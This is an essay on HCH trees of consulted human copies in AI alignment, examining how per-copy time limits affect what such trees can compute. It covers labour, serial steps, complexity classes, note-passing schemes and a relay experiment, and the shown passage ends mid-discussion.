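# Time limits on each copy in human consultation trees, and what such trees can compute

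## Trees of consulted copies and the time each copy is given

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is a thought experiment from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to do what their operators want. A person receives a question and may ask copies of themselves further questions. Each copy may do the same, so the copies form a tree, with the original question at the top and smaller questions below it. Alignment researchers use the tree to model what a person would conclude with the help of a vast amount of thinking, and to guide how they might train AI systems to answer hard questions. Many versions limit each copy to a short working time, such as fifteen minutes, an hour or a day. Even if such a tree contains a billion copies, none of them thinks about anything for longer than a day.

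### The definition, and how the recursion ends

In *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first posted in January 2016), Paul Christiano imagines a man, Hugh, who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he could consult the machine. When Hugh consults it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on, which is why the acronym HCH contains itself. Christiano thought this was the best available way to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. A node is one copy working on one question, from receiving the question to answering it.

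The definition looks circular, but Hugh can get an answer if he answers whatever he can himself and splits anything too complicated into smaller questions. In the comments on Christiano's essay, a reader, Richard Kennaway, asked how the process could ever end. If Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, then his copy must also ask the machine, and so on forever. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this happens if Hugh passes every question on unchanged, because no copy does any of the work.

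Vaniver's example is a mathematical conjecture. Hugh cannot prove it, but he sees that he could with three lemmas (smaller results used to prove a larger one), A, B and C. He sends each to a separate copy. The copy that receives A cannot prove it either, but could with three lemmas of its own, Aa, Ab and Ac. The copy that receives Aa finds a proof and writes it down. The proof goes back to the copy working on A, who reviews the results for all three lemmas, each of which may be proved, disproved or undecided. This copy then either settles A or sends out more questions. Hugh does the same with A, B and C.

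Copies in different branches know nothing of each other, so the tree may prove the same useful lemma thousands of times. A copy can also get stuck and report upward that it made no progress. Questions can also form a loop, where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Vaniver suggested that Hugh attach to each question a record of the questions above it, so that a copy further down can notice the loop.

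If the chain of questions never ends, the definition no longer specifies a single machine. The commenter cousin_it worried about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. Such an answer would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that such cases have a whole class of solutions, and said he would not count on a method finding the good one by magic.

Kennaway also objected that if Hugh asks the machine only about questions smaller than his own and does the rest of the work himself, the tree yields only what he would have worked out unaided, at best faster. This seems right if Hugh has unlimited patience and time, since he could prove every lemma himself. It is no longer obvious when each copy must finish within a fixed period. The tree can then do far more work than any single copy could, but it is an open question whether that work adds up to what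 one Hugh would have produced over a long life.

### The person and the clock

Christiano's essay sets no time limit. Rafael Harth, commenting some years later, pointed out that the essay therefore describes a family of schemes with two parameters, the person, h, and the time each copy has to think, t. h determines what every node knows at the start, how clever it is and how well it splits up questions, while t determines how far each node can get beyond that starting point before it has to answer.

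The clock measures only the time a node spends working. In Harth's version, it stops when the node consults another and restarts when the answer arrives. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, from Ought, a nonprofit that has studied how to break up thinking in this way, explains why. If answers took real time to come back, the whole tree would have to finish within the top node's allowance, and there would be little point in delegating. With the clock stopped, a node that has fifteen minutes can delegate a question that takes the copies below it a thousand years of work and, by its own clock, read the answer a moment later.

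Reading the question, thinking, writing questions for other copies, reading their answers and writing a reply all use up t. If it takes one minute to write a question and read the answer, a fifteen-minute node can consult other copies at most fifteen times, even if it does nothing else.

Ought noticed that if human workers play the nodes, pausing the timer while they wait for an answer gives them extra time to think, because people can't halt as a computer program can. Ought preferred to solve this by bringing in a new worker after each consultation, who would have only the previous worker's notes. The literal tree is useful as something to approximate, but it can't be built, as Harth said, because it needs infinitely many copies of the same person and the ability to freeze them.

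HCH also comes in weak and strong forms. In weak HCH, nodes communicate only by passing questions down and answers up. In strong HCH, as Alex Zhu describes it in *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (2018), nodes can also message one another directly and can read and write a shared external memory. Zhu warned that most people hear "HCH" and think of the weak form, while Christiano had come to mean the strong one. Christiano endorsed Zhu's account as a reasonable representation of his views. The form affects what the tree can compute, so two people who disagree about what HCH can do may be talking about different trees.

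### Why anyone wants such a tree

Ought's *Factored Cognition* introduces the idea with a thought experiment. In fifteen minutes with a computer, you could answer many questions by looking things up, doing calculations and weighing a few considerations. You could answer many more if you could delegate up to a hundred tasks to copies of yourself, each with fifteen minutes of its own time but running so fast that you see its answer at once. Giving each of those copies a hundred assistants would add another ten thousand copies, and you could keep adding levels in the same way.

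Amplification means making a more capable system by letting many copies of an agent work together like this. Factored cognition is the broader idea that a hard piece of thinking can be done as many small, mostly independent tasks.

Each new level of amplification multiplies the number of copies, so the computation required grows quickly. Researchers therefore follow amplification with distillation, the other half of the scheme, in which they train a single fast model to reproduce what the amplified group does. Copies of that model become the assistants in a new group, which is used to train a better model, and the cycle repeats. Zhu compares each round to two steps forward and one step back. The new model is stronger than the agent that the round began with, but much weaker than the group that trained it.

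Nobody in this plan ever builds the full tree. Zhu insists that no model along the way thinks like an HCH internally, and that imitation supplies only part of the training. The tree is used to judge how far the procedure could go. William Saunders (2018) writes in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* that one can bound what the procedure could accomplish by asking what its overseer (the person or system that supervises) could do by delegating to copies of itself. For a human overseer, that is HCH. So if a tree of people with fifteen minutes each could never work out a theory in physics, however large it grew, then repeated rounds of amplifying and distilling those people give no reason to expect a model that can.

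Starting from people is attractive partly for safety reasons. Saunders notes that a system whose parts act like humans would tend to consider problems as humans do, with common sense about what people want, and to reach solutions that people can follow.

### Why the limits are short

Long time limits make it hard to train a model to do a node's work, though in the thought experiment each copy could easily think for a year. The model has to learn from complete examples, each containing the question the node received, the questions it asked, and the answer it gave. One person who spends fifteen minutes on each example can produce a thousand in 250 hours, or about six working weeks. If each example takes a month, the same thousand take eighty-three years. Machine learning usually requires far more than a thousand examples.

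Long stretches of private thought also leave a poor record of the reasoning. Ought wrote that the only concrete way it knew to turn thinking into training data was to record people taking explicit actions in narrow contexts, which means breaking deliberation into many small tasks. If someone thinks for a month and then writes a brilliant answer, a model trained on only the question and the answer would have little evidence of how the person got from one to the other.

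The other motive is security. Saunders describes the fear that some input, which might be a misleading philosophical argument or a piece of blackmail, would corrupt a node and make it sabotage the rest. A corrupted node could pass the input on in its own messages, and the more nodes a tree has, the more likely it is that one of them will be corrupted. Saunders attributes to Christiano the remedy of limiting each node to a set of inputs small enough that one could hope to check that none of them is harmful. Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of ten thousand words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word phrases, and 10³⁰ corresponds to phrases of only about seven words.

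This is a limit on what a node reads rather than on how long it works, though the two tend to go together. A node that sees seven words at a time has little use for a month, and a node with fifteen minutes has no time to read a book written to mislead it. But someone who reads 250 words a minute can read about 3,750 words in that time, which is plenty for a misleading argument. A short time limit alone therefore gives only a little of the protection Christiano wanted.

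### The limits that people have named

Ought gives fifteen minutes both to the worker in its taxonomy and to the person with a hundred assistants. Saunders gives between fifteen minutes and a day to an overseer, who may read as much of the input as the time allows. Harth uses an hour as his example. He says it is unclear whether a tree of one-hour copies of any person would answer questions at a superhuman level, and that this depends on some version of factored cognition being true. The commenter cousin_it proposed a day.

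These look like round numbers chosen to make a thought experiment easy to picture, so no single one deserves much weight. The spread between them still matters, because an eight-hour day is thirty-two times as long as fifteen minutes, and a bright person new to a subject can do things in a day that they can't do in fifteen minutes.

cousin_it's proposal was the most definite of them, and it drew a definite answer. Each person gets one day and ten queries to the next level, and the tree has ten levels. What is the hardest problem it could solve? Christiano replied that this was in the ballpark of going from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the nodes may use pointers, which are short references to a larger object that a node can pass along without reading the object itself. He added that it was hard to know, and that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it was one of them: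 a day is not even enough to get fluent in calculus.

Both reactions have some merit. A full tree of that shape has about 1.1 billion nodes, and at a day each they do about three million years of work in total, far more than physicists needed. But each copy starts afresh, whereas the physicists could build on what they had learned on earlier days.

A mathematician might spend two years on the conjecture from Vaniver's example. She studies the neighbouring theory until she can use it without looking things up. After some months she has a feel for which lemmas are likely to be true, often well before she can explain why. In the second year she may decide that she has been trying to prove the wrong statement, and that a different one is true and more useful. But Hugh, at the top of his tree, has to write down lemmas A, B and C using what he knew when the question arrived and whatever he can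 learn before his time runs out. The copy that receives lemma A starts with the same knowledge Hugh had at the start.

Learning a subject, becoming familiar with a problem and changing one's mind about what the problem is all seem to happen within one person over a long time. Which of these could still happen in a tree where no copy works for longer than a day?

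## What a time limit restricts and what a larger tree makes up for

Suppose someone asks Hugh whether a 120,000-word history book contradicts itself. At 250 words a minute, he needs one eight-hour day to read it once. With a fifteen-minute limit, he has to answer after reading 1/32 of the book. Thirty-two copies of Hugh could read the whole book between them, but it is much less clear that they would then know what a single reader of the whole book knows.

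A short time limit reduces four quantities that are often confused in arguments about HCH. Total labour is the combined working time of all the nodes. Chain length is the length of the longest sequence of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Message size is the most that one node can pass to another. Carried state is the information that survives when one node ends and another continues its work. A larger tree can restore total labour and chain length, but not message size or carried state.

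### Labour, and the cost of asking

cousin_it's tree, with ten levels and ten queries per copy, does about 8.9 billion hours of work if its 1,111,111,111 nodes each work an eight-hour day. Cutting the limit to fifteen minutes divides this by 32, leaving about 280 million hours. But each new level multiplies the number of nodes by roughly ten, so two more levels bring the total to about 28 billion hours, three times what the original tree did. By this count a short limit is almost free.

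The trouble is that ten queries have to fit into fifteen minutes. Say a node needs three minutes to read its task and write its reply, and four minutes for each question it asks, including the time to read the answer. A node with a whole day can ask ten questions and still have more than seven hours to think. A node with fifteen minutes can ask only three. In general, if t is the time limit, s the fixed time for reading and replying, and q the time per question, the number of questions b that a node can ask is bounded by

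b ≤ (t − s)/q.

A tree in which every node asks three questions has (3ᵏ − 1)/2 nodes after k levels. To match the labour of the original, it needs 32 times as many nodes, or about 35.6 billion. Twenty-two levels contain 15.7 billion nodes and twenty-three contain 47.1 billion, so the tree needs twenty-three levels rather than the twelve suggested by the first calculation.

Even that is too favourable to the short limit, because a node that asks three questions spends all fifteen of its minutes reading and writing and has no time to think. All the thinking happens on the bottom level, which contains two thirds of the nodes, each with twelve minutes to think. If only thinking time counts as labour, the tree needs a twenty-fourth level. This is still not many, but it assumes that splitting a question takes no thought, and splitting is often the hardest part of a problem. If each node asks only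 two questions, it has four minutes to decide what they should be, but the tree then needs thirty-six levels to match the original labour (counting all working time again).

With less than eleven minutes, a node can ask at most one question, so the tree becomes a line in which each new level adds a single node. At ten minutes per node, matching the original labour would take a line of 53 billion copies. With less than seven minutes, a node can ask nothing, and there is no tree. The figures of three and four minutes are invented, and questions that need a lot of background would take longer. But whatever the figures are, there is some limit below which adding levels no longer increases the total labour quickly.

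### Steps that have to wait for other steps

Some work can't be shared out, however many people are willing to help. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, expresses this for a task of fixed size. If N helpers can share a fraction f of the work perfectly, and the rest has to happen in order, then the group finishes faster than one worker by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/N).

As N grows, S approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − f). If a tenth of a job has to be done one step at a time, adding helpers can't make the whole job more than ten times as fast.

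Mieczkowski, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *People evaluate idle collaborators based on their impact on task efficiency*, apply Amdahl's law to people clearing up after a dinner party. Any number of guests can carry plates, but if there is one sink, only one can wash. If washing is half the job, no number of guests can finish in less than half the time one person would take. In four experiments with 1,124 participants, people were more forgiving of an idle guest when that guest's help would have sped up the work less. A variant of Amdahl's law that accounted for the number of guests, the amount of work and the bottlenecks predicted these judgments better than simpler rules did. The experiments show that people have a fair sense of the limit, but they did not time any groups at work. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports timings for teams of language models whose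 subtasks the researchers had assigned in advance. The gain from a larger team depended on how many subtasks had to wait for others, and it stayed within Amdahl's bound.

The law concerns speed, which doesn't matter in HCH. A node's clock stops while it waits, so a long serial part (the steps that have to happen in order) delays the answer without using up the waiting node's allowance. But one node may run out of time before it finishes the serial part. Suppose a research project takes 200 working days, of which twenty have to happen in order. Unlimited helpers could bring it down to just over twenty days. If each worker has one day, the serial part needs at least twenty workers, one after another. If each has fifteen minutes, it needs at least 640, with 639 handovers between them.

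Invention may be mostly serial work. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) models AI-assisted work on the assumption that AI agents can share the routine subtasks, but a human has to think through the novel ones in order, so adding agents doesn't help with those. The paper's simulations show what follows from this assumption but don't test it. If the assumption is right, the parts of research that people most want from HCH are the ones with the most handovers.

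Whether a tree can hold a long chain depends on how its nodes ask their questions. If every node sends all its questions at once, no answer can influence another question, and a chain can't be longer than one path through the tree. In cousin_it's tree that path is ten days long, or eighty hours, and a tree of fifteen-minute nodes needs 320 levels to match it. But if each node waits for one answer before writing the next question, a chain can run through every node in the tree.

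For example, suppose Hugh has to apply some operation 1,024 times, each time to the previous result. He asks one copy to apply it 512 times to the starting value, then gives the result to a second copy and asks for another 512. Each copy splits its own job in the same way, until the copies at the bottom apply the operation once. Eleven levels are enough for 1,024 steps in strict order, and thirty-one for a billion, even though no node asks more than two questions. A larger tree can therefore carry out a long chain of steps despite the time limit, provided that everything the next step needs fits into a message. This is usually true when the result is a number, but it may not be when the next step depends on whatever a researcher has in her head after 512 days on a problem.

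### What no message can hold

A copy can read 3,750 words in fifteen minutes and 120,000 in a day, and adding levels to the tree doesn't change either figure. In the history book example, a copy can spot a contradiction within its own portion. But to spot a contradiction between chapters 2 and 19, some copy has to see both passages, or good enough summaries of them.

The tree can do this by checking every pair of passages in the book. If the book is split into eighty pieces of 1,500 words, there are 3,160 pairs. Each pair goes to a copy, who spends twelve minutes reading and has three left to say whether the pieces conflict. That takes 790 hours of work, compared with eight for the single reader. If a contradiction only shows when three passages are side by side, the pieces have to shrink to 1,000 words so that a copy can still read all three in twelve minutes. There are then 280,840 sets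 of three, and checking them all takes about 70,000 hours, or thirty-five working years.

So extra labour can make up for some of what a short message loses, but the labour needed rises steeply with the number of passages someone has to see together. Good summaries would reduce it. If the author becomes less fair to one side as the book goes on, copies could score each chapter for fairness and another copy could read the scores. But some copy would have to think of checking fairness before anyone had noticed the drift, whereas a person reading the whole book might notice it without looking for it.

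A reader on page 300 of a book relies a lot on what she remembers of the first 299 pages. If a copy in the tree reads for fifteen minutes and then writes a 200-word answer, only those 200 words remain. Notes and pointers can pass on more, but each copy still has only fifteen minutes to look at any of this material.

A larger tree holds more information in total, because each node keeps what it knows while it waits for an answer. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) study language models that can call themselves on subtasks. They call the text stored across all open calls "global space" and the longest text in any single call "local space". Deeper recursion increases global space but doesn't change local space. They also point out that recursion doesn't shorten the input a call has to read. If the answer is hidden somewhere in a long document, some call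 has to get the right part of it.

This is already a problem for the history book. With only fifteen minutes, the Hugh at the top of the tree doesn't have time to read the book and divide it into eighty pieces. Without pointers, he also can't pass on pages he hasn't dealt with himself, so the brute-force search can't start.

### A fixed limit gives a finite table

For any fixed t, a person can read or write a message of at most some length L. Without pointers, a question longer than L can't enter the tree. At fifteen minutes, L is about 3,750 words, and a vocabulary of ten thousand words allows about 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ questions of that length. If every copy starts in the same state and responds to the same messages in the same way, each question has one answer, so the whole tree, however large, amounts to a finite table of questions and answers. A one-day limit gives a larger but still finite table,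 with about 10⁴⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ entries.

Extra depth doesn't get around this. If a question turns up again below itself, the copy that receives it will do exactly what the earlier copy did, so the question will keep recurring forever. No path in a tree that finishes can therefore be longer than the number of possible questions, and allowing more levels than that changes nothing.

In practice this ceiling is hardly a restriction. A table with 10¹⁵⁰⁰⁰ entries has room for every question of that length that anyone will ever ask, and its being finite doesn't show whether its answers are any good. The argument matters more for theoretical claims about HCH. Computer scientists describe the power of a method by the kinds of problem it can solve for inputs of every length. A tree with a fixed limit and no pointers can't receive inputs of every length, so any such claim about HCH depends on the limit growing.

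### Letting the limit grow with the question

Let n be the length of the question at the top, and let each node have time polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ steps. Every node's limit now grows with the length of the question, and nodes can send messages of polynomial length. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. EXP is the class of those it can solve in exponential time, meaning at most 2 to the power of some polynomial in n. Every problem in P is in PSPACE, and every problem in PSPACE is in EXP.

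The standard idealised computer is the Turing machine, which has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads and writes one cell at a time, and a fixed rule for what to do next. One can write its whole run as a table, with a row for each step and a column for each cell. Each entry gives the cell's symbol at that step and, if the head is there, the machine's internal state.

Suppose first that the machine uses only a polynomial amount of memory, so a whole row of the table fits into a message. Hugh can give a copy a row and ask which row the machine will reach 2ᵏ steps later. The copy asks a second copy for the row after half that many steps, passes that row to a third copy with the same question, and reports the answer. A copy asked about a single step applies the rule itself. This is the same halving as in the example with 1,024 steps.

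A machine with polynomial memory has at most exponentially many different rows. If it doesn't stop within that many steps, it repeats a row and loops forever, so a polynomial value of k is enough, and the tree needs only polynomially many levels. A tree of that depth can't solve anything outside PSPACE, because an ordinary computer could simulate it one branch at a time, storing only the nodes on the current path. That path has polynomially many nodes, each with a polynomial amount of text. Trees of polynomial depth therefore solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

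A machine that runs for exponential time may fill exponentially many cells, so a row of its table may be too long for any message. Hugh can still ask what is in cell j at step i. The answer depends only on that cell and its two neighbours at step i − 1, so the copy asks three questions and applies the machine's rule. At step 0, a copy reads the answer off the original input. The questions stay short because a 1,000-digit binary number can pick out any one of about 10³⁰¹ rows. But each level goes back only one step, so the tree may have to be exponentially deep.

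With unlimited depth, the tree can solve everything in EXP and nothing more. There are only exponentially many questions of polynomial length, so a computer could work out the answer to each once and store it in a table, like the earlier finite table except that this one grows with n.

The method is very wasteful. Working out one entry at step 100 involves at most 10,201 different entries, but copies in separate branches can't share their results, so the full tree has about 8 × 10⁴⁷ nodes. The thought experiment ignores the resources this would take.

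These results agree with what the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger found in 2020. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), he argues that repeated amplification and distillation by imitation would end in HCH, given unlimited data, model size and training time. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* (2020), he assumes a person who can do any polynomial-time calculation and nothing harder, and shows that weak HCH reaches at least PSPACE. In his proof, each copy in a line carries out one step and passes the whole tape to the next. The line is as long as the computation, which may be exponential, so this proof doesn't show that polynomial depth is enough, but the halving argument does.

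His July 2020 follow-up, *Weak HCH accesses EXP*, raised the result to EXP by having copies ask what a single cell holds at a single step. It credits Sam Eisenstat with help on the proof. It counts cells from the head, whereas the argument above counts from a fixed point on the tape. As printed, one line of the strategy seems to return a cell's old symbol just after the head has overwritten it, but the copy already has enough information to work out the new one.

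Hubinger's proofs give only lower bounds. Yang and colleagues prove both upper and lower bounds for their self-calling models. With unlimited depth and local space S, at least as large as the input, the models solve exactly the problems that take time up to 2 to the power of a constant times S. Their limit is on how much text a call can hold. A call keeps everything it writes, so this also limits how long it can work without help, and with polynomial space a model that never calls itself can solve only problems in P. With a constant number of levels, the models reach PSPACE, though they may need exponentially many sequential calls, which a limit on space alone allows. A node with polynomial time can ask only polynomially many questions, so a tree of such nodes with a constant number of levels does a polynomial amount of work and stays within P. With polynomially many levels, the tree reaches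 PSPACE, so the added depth makes up for the time limit on each node. One person with polynomial working space and unlimited time can solve the same class of problems as this deeper tree.

| Limit on each node | Depth of the tree | Problems it can solve |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed time, no pointers | Any | A finite table of questions |
| Polynomial time, no pointers | Constant | P |
| Polynomial time, no pointers | Polynomial | PSPACE |
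| Polynomial time, no pointers | Unlimited | EXP |
| Polynomial time, with pointers | Unlimited | Every problem a computer can decide (Hubinger) |

A commenter under *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* questioned how much this tells us about people. A person can solve a small case of a very hard kind of puzzle but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, even though multiplication is in P. Complexity classes describe how difficulty grows with the size of the input, while people have fixed resources. This objection seems right, and it is the same point as the one about the finite table.

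I find another gap more serious.

In these proofs, each copy looks at a few symbols and applies a rule, and a program written in advance determines how to split every question. The proofs show that short-lived copies can, in principle, carry out a very long computation whose steps depend on one another. They don't show whether Hugh could find a way to split up a conjecture he doesn't understand.

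### Searching for a house

In 2021, commenters argued about this under a post by Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher. Their example was a business owner who needs a contract but knows no law. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year would do as well as one who was already an expert, and hoped that amplification might provide the same benefit as that year of study. One reader asked where people had got the idea that HCH yields the benefits of one person thinking for a long time, and said he saw no reason to expect that.

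Cotra answered with the example of a house search. She would consider hundreds of cities, each with dozens of neighbourhoods, and would care about dozens of features of each neighbourhood, such as safety, price and walkability. Given enough time, she would check every neighbourhood herself and pick the best. With many clones, she could assign one to each feature of each neighbourhood. Another clone would combine the reports on a neighbourhood into an overall judgment, and a knockout tournament between neighbourhoods would select one to report to the original Cotra.

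If the search covers 200 cities, with twenty-four neighbourhoods each and twenty-four features per neighbourhood, it requires 115,200 checks. At fifteen minutes each, they would take one person about fourteen working years, but no check depends on any other, so many copies can do them at once. The tournament among the 4,800 neighbourhoods takes thirteen rounds. A fifteen-minute node that can ask only three questions can't collect twenty-four reports, but three levels of such nodes can collect twenty-seven. The reports are short, and a clone who checks the parks in one neighbourhood needs to know nothing about the schools in another. A tree of short-lived copies can do this search about as well as one patient person because the search needs a lot of labour but only a short chain of steps, small messages and almost no carried state.

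The sceptical reader replied that this assumes problems factor, meaning that they split into parts people can work on separately. Cotra agreed that the hope depends on this, at least for judging how good an AI system's proposed action is. Christiano said that HCH can be thought of as a person thinking for a long time if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will. Shah said the comparison didn't have to be literally true, because he only needed a large team of copies of a non-expert to be as capable as an expert. The sceptic preferred that wording. He said the original phrase suggested a structural similarity that doesn't exist, and that HCH is more like an "infinite bureaucracy".

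By the end they disagreed less than at the start. The sceptic is right about the structure, and Cotra's example shows that for some tasks the structure doesn't matter. But the contract that started the argument is a different kind of task from the house. After a year of study, the owner can see what could go wrong with a clause because he knows hundreds of cases and rules. If each copy works for fifteen minutes, it takes a line of 8,000 copies to match a year of 250 eight-hour working days, and they have to pass on everything the owner would learn about the law through 7,999 handovers.

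## Handing unfinished work to the next copy

The business owner could split his year of legal study into 8,000 fifteen-minute sessions, each done by a new copy of himself. Each copy would read the previous copy's notes, continue the work, and leave notes for the next. If this works, a tree can emulate one person thinking for a long time, because it can contain a line of copies who together do the work he would have done alone.

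If a copy could hand over its entire state of mind, the claim would be true but not very useful. Each copy would continue exactly where the last one stopped, so a line of fifteen-minute copies would be equivalent to the owner working for a year. The short limit would also lose its purpose, because nobody could check what passed from one copy to the next, and an argument that misled the owner in March would still mislead him in June. The limit is worth having only if each copy hands over something much smaller than a mind, which it can write down and another copy can read. The claim therefore depends on how much of a year's thinking can be passed on in writing.

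### Notes for a successor

The simplest way to continue someone's work is what Ought calls iteration. H is a worker with fifteen minutes, x is the task, and n is the number of workers who will take a turn. For three turns, the formula is

f(x, n = 3) = H(x, 0, H(x, 1, H(x, 2, "init"))).

It runs from the inside out. The innermost worker receives the task, an empty starting note and the number 2, which means two turns remain after this one. The next worker receives the task, the number 1 and whatever the first one wrote. The last worker sees a 0 and knows it is time to answer.

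Weak HCH already allows this, with each copy asking at most one question. Hugh asks a copy for the notes that n − 1 sessions of work would produce, that copy asks another for the notes from n − 2 sessions, and so on until one copy starts from nothing. Each copy then adds its own session of work to the notes and passes them back up the line.

Each worker reads the task, the counter and the notes, then writes new notes. Anything the worker thought but didn't write down is lost. Suppose a mathematician spends twelve minutes on a proof by induction, begins to doubt the approach, and writes "tried induction, didn't work". Her successor can't tell whether induction failed for a reason or she ran out of time. If she had continued the work herself, she would have known, and she would probably also have remembered which step made her uneasy.

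### What it costs to get started

Suppose the notes take ten minutes to read. A copy with fifteen minutes then has five left for work, while a copy with eight hours has 470 and loses only about 2 percent of its time. It takes 94 fifteen-minute copies, working one after another for a total of 23.5 hours, to do the same 470 minutes of work. If every copy also needs three minutes to write notes for the next one, each fifteen-minute copy works for only two minutes, and it takes 234 of them to match the eight-hour copy.

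The short-lived copies need three or seven times as much labour, but labour is free in the thought experiment, so this matters much less than whether the notes grow. Suppose each fifteen-minute copy adds 100 words and nobody deletes anything. At 250 words a minute, every later copy spends 24 seconds reading each addition. The thirty-eighth copy has 3,700 words to read and twelve seconds left to work, and the thirty-ninth can't finish reading. By then the line has done about 4.8 hours of work, and more copies would add nothing. A line of day-long copies who write at the same rate, 3,200 words a day, also stops after thirty-eight copies. It does about 154 hours of work first, or nineteen working days, which is still well short of a year.

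The copies can keep going forever if they delete as much from the notes as they add. Holding the notes at 2,500 words leaves each copy five minutes to work. But the eight-thousandth copy of the business owner then knows only what he knew at the start plus about ten pages of notes, which is too little space for a year of contract law.

Copies can also divide the notes, so that no copy has to read them all. Suppose a page takes one minute to read, and each page above the bottom level lists ten further pages. A copy can then get from the top page to any one of 10,000 pages at the bottom in five minutes, by reading five pages, provided the headings are accurate and it knows what it is looking for. Reading all the bottom pages, which hold 2.5 million words, would take 167 hours. The second condition is harder to meet, because a copy that is checking clause 14 of the contract and doesn't suspect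 that tax law affects it has no reason to open the pages on tax. The owner who had studied for a year might think of tax without being asked.

### Questions, answers and pointers

Recursion handles unfinished work differently. A copy asks further copies questions, as in the basic definition of HCH, and gets back only their answers. Hugh loses whatever the copies below him learned and didn't report, but he keeps all his own thinking because he is frozen while he waits and resumes exactly where he was. Ought's version with real people lacks this advantage because it replaces the worker after every consultation.

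Since no real system can make unlimited calls, Ought also suggested that each worker receive a budget of calls and decide how much of it to give to each question. Unused calls come back with the answer. Hugh therefore has to guess how hard a question is before anyone has worked on it. If he guesses too low, he gets an incomplete answer and can ask again with a larger budget, but the new copy starts from scratch unless he includes good notes on what the first one found.

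Neither iteration nor recursion helps with an object too large to describe in a message. Ought's example is a list of a million items to be sorted, which nobody could hand to the first worker. Pointers solve this because a worker can pass one on without opening it. Opening a pointer may reveal only part of the object, such as a few sentences of a book and a pointer to the rest.

With pointers, the Hugh who has fifteen minutes and a 120,000-word history book can begin work. If the book is stored as two halves, each stored as two halves, and so on, he can ask other copies about each half without reading a page himself. Seven rounds of halving leave pieces of fewer than 1,000 words. Pointers don't help anyone notice that chapter 2 contradicts chapter 19, because some copy still has to open both passages, and text that no copy opens can't affect the answer.

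In strong HCH a pointer can also refer to another copy, which avoids some repeated preparation. Suppose a copy spends ten minutes reading a chapter. Because copies are digital, the system can then save the copy's state and let a hundred others send it questions. Each question goes to a fresh duplicate of the saved copy, which has read the chapter and has five minutes left. Without this, a hundred copies would have to read the chapter separately. But each duplicate has still read only ten minutes' worth of text, so this saves labour without letting any copy know more. Ought pointed out that human workers can't be saved and resumed this way. Different people have to stand in for the saved copy and work from its notes.

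### A worker made out of workers

In all of these schemes, a copy reads its question and decides what to do next. Christiano's meta-execution gives that decision to another tree, a group of workers whose task is to choose the copy's next action. They see the question only through pointers. In Ought's illustration, the top message is "The question that starts with word #2 and continues with words #3". Opening #2 gives a pointer to the word's first letter and another to the rest of its letters. The group can therefore work out what to do with the question without any member reading all of it.

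The group receives a pointer to a description of the simulated worker's situation and returns a single action, such as opening a pointer, asking a question or sending a reply. If the description includes the worker's memory, the group also returns an updated memory. This matters for the emulation claim because the worker can then remember far more than any real copy has time to read, and can continue for any number of steps. If each step takes a thousand copies to decide, a worker who takes a million steps uses a billion copies.

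Of all the devices, this one comes closest to one person thinking for a long time. It also offers a way around the problem with clause 14. One copy asks whether anything in memory affects the clause, and 10,000 others each compare the clause with one page of notes. The copy that gets the page on tax sees the connection, so the simulated owner is reminded of tax law by an exhaustive search rather than by his own memory.

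The search works if one page is enough to see the connection. If someone has to see two pages alongside the clause, there are about 50 million pairs to check, and if they need three, there are about 167 billion sets. A tree can contain that many copies, but nobody is likely to build one that large. The notes also have to contain the relevant fact. A lawyer who has read hundreds of contracts may feel that a clause is odd before she can say what is wrong with it, and her predecessors can't have filed a page on something none of them could put into words. Meta-execution also rules out anything a person can do only by taking in a whole sentence at once, such as translating it well.

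### Memory that every copy can change

So far, a copy can only return something new and cannot alter what another has written. Ought preferred this arrangement because it gives every copy the clear job of returning whatever would most help whoever asked. If copies can change things elsewhere in the tree, it is harder to say what each should be trying to do.

In the most ambitious scheme that Ought considered, every question has a workspace containing the question, some notes and the current answer. The workspace stays open after the answer is sent. Each copy receives one workspace and either makes a small improvement or passes. If it changes an answer, the system marks the workspaces that used the old answer as stale, and further copies revise them. So if someone finds a hole in the proof of lemma A after Hugh has relied on it, the correction can still reach him. Copies also don't have to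 prepare their unfinished work for a successor, because it stays in the workspace. The workspaces could also hold a theory that the copies develop over time.

Each copy receives a workspace and passes on a slightly better one. Ought noted that someone who had worked on a page from the start would have seen every version of it, whereas a newcomer sees only the latest. The newcomer may put back a mistake that an earlier copy removed. Keeping all the old versions would prevent this, but reading them would take up more of each copy's fifteen minutes.

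Each copy sees only one workspace, so none can judge which workspace most needs attention. Ought suggested going through them all repeatedly. It also worried that every copy might do something sensible with its own workspace while the project as a whole went wrong, so it proposed letting copies use pointers to inspect the record of the whole computation. But the record is far too large for any one copy to read, so they would have to understand it in pieces. If they can't solve hard problems in pieces, they may not be able to understand the record that way either. Ought recognized this difficulty and didn't claim to have solved it.

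In principle, a tree with pointers and a shared memory can pass on anything that someone has written down. Whether people can write down enough, and use it in a few minutes, is partly an empirical question.

### A relay of programmers

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes the most direct test of iteration. Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on problems from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both some mathematics and a working program. One is to count the ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive integers. Each player had ten minutes. The first player saw only the problem, then made notes in a shared document and wrote code in a shared editor. The next player, who was new to the problem, continued from those notes and code. The relay ended when someone got the right answer, which the website could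 check.

The players started forty problems and solved four. Only twenty-five problems had chains of more than five people. The players worked for a total of forty-eight hours, an average of seventy-two minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one of their players, working alone, would have needed between twenty and ninety minutes.

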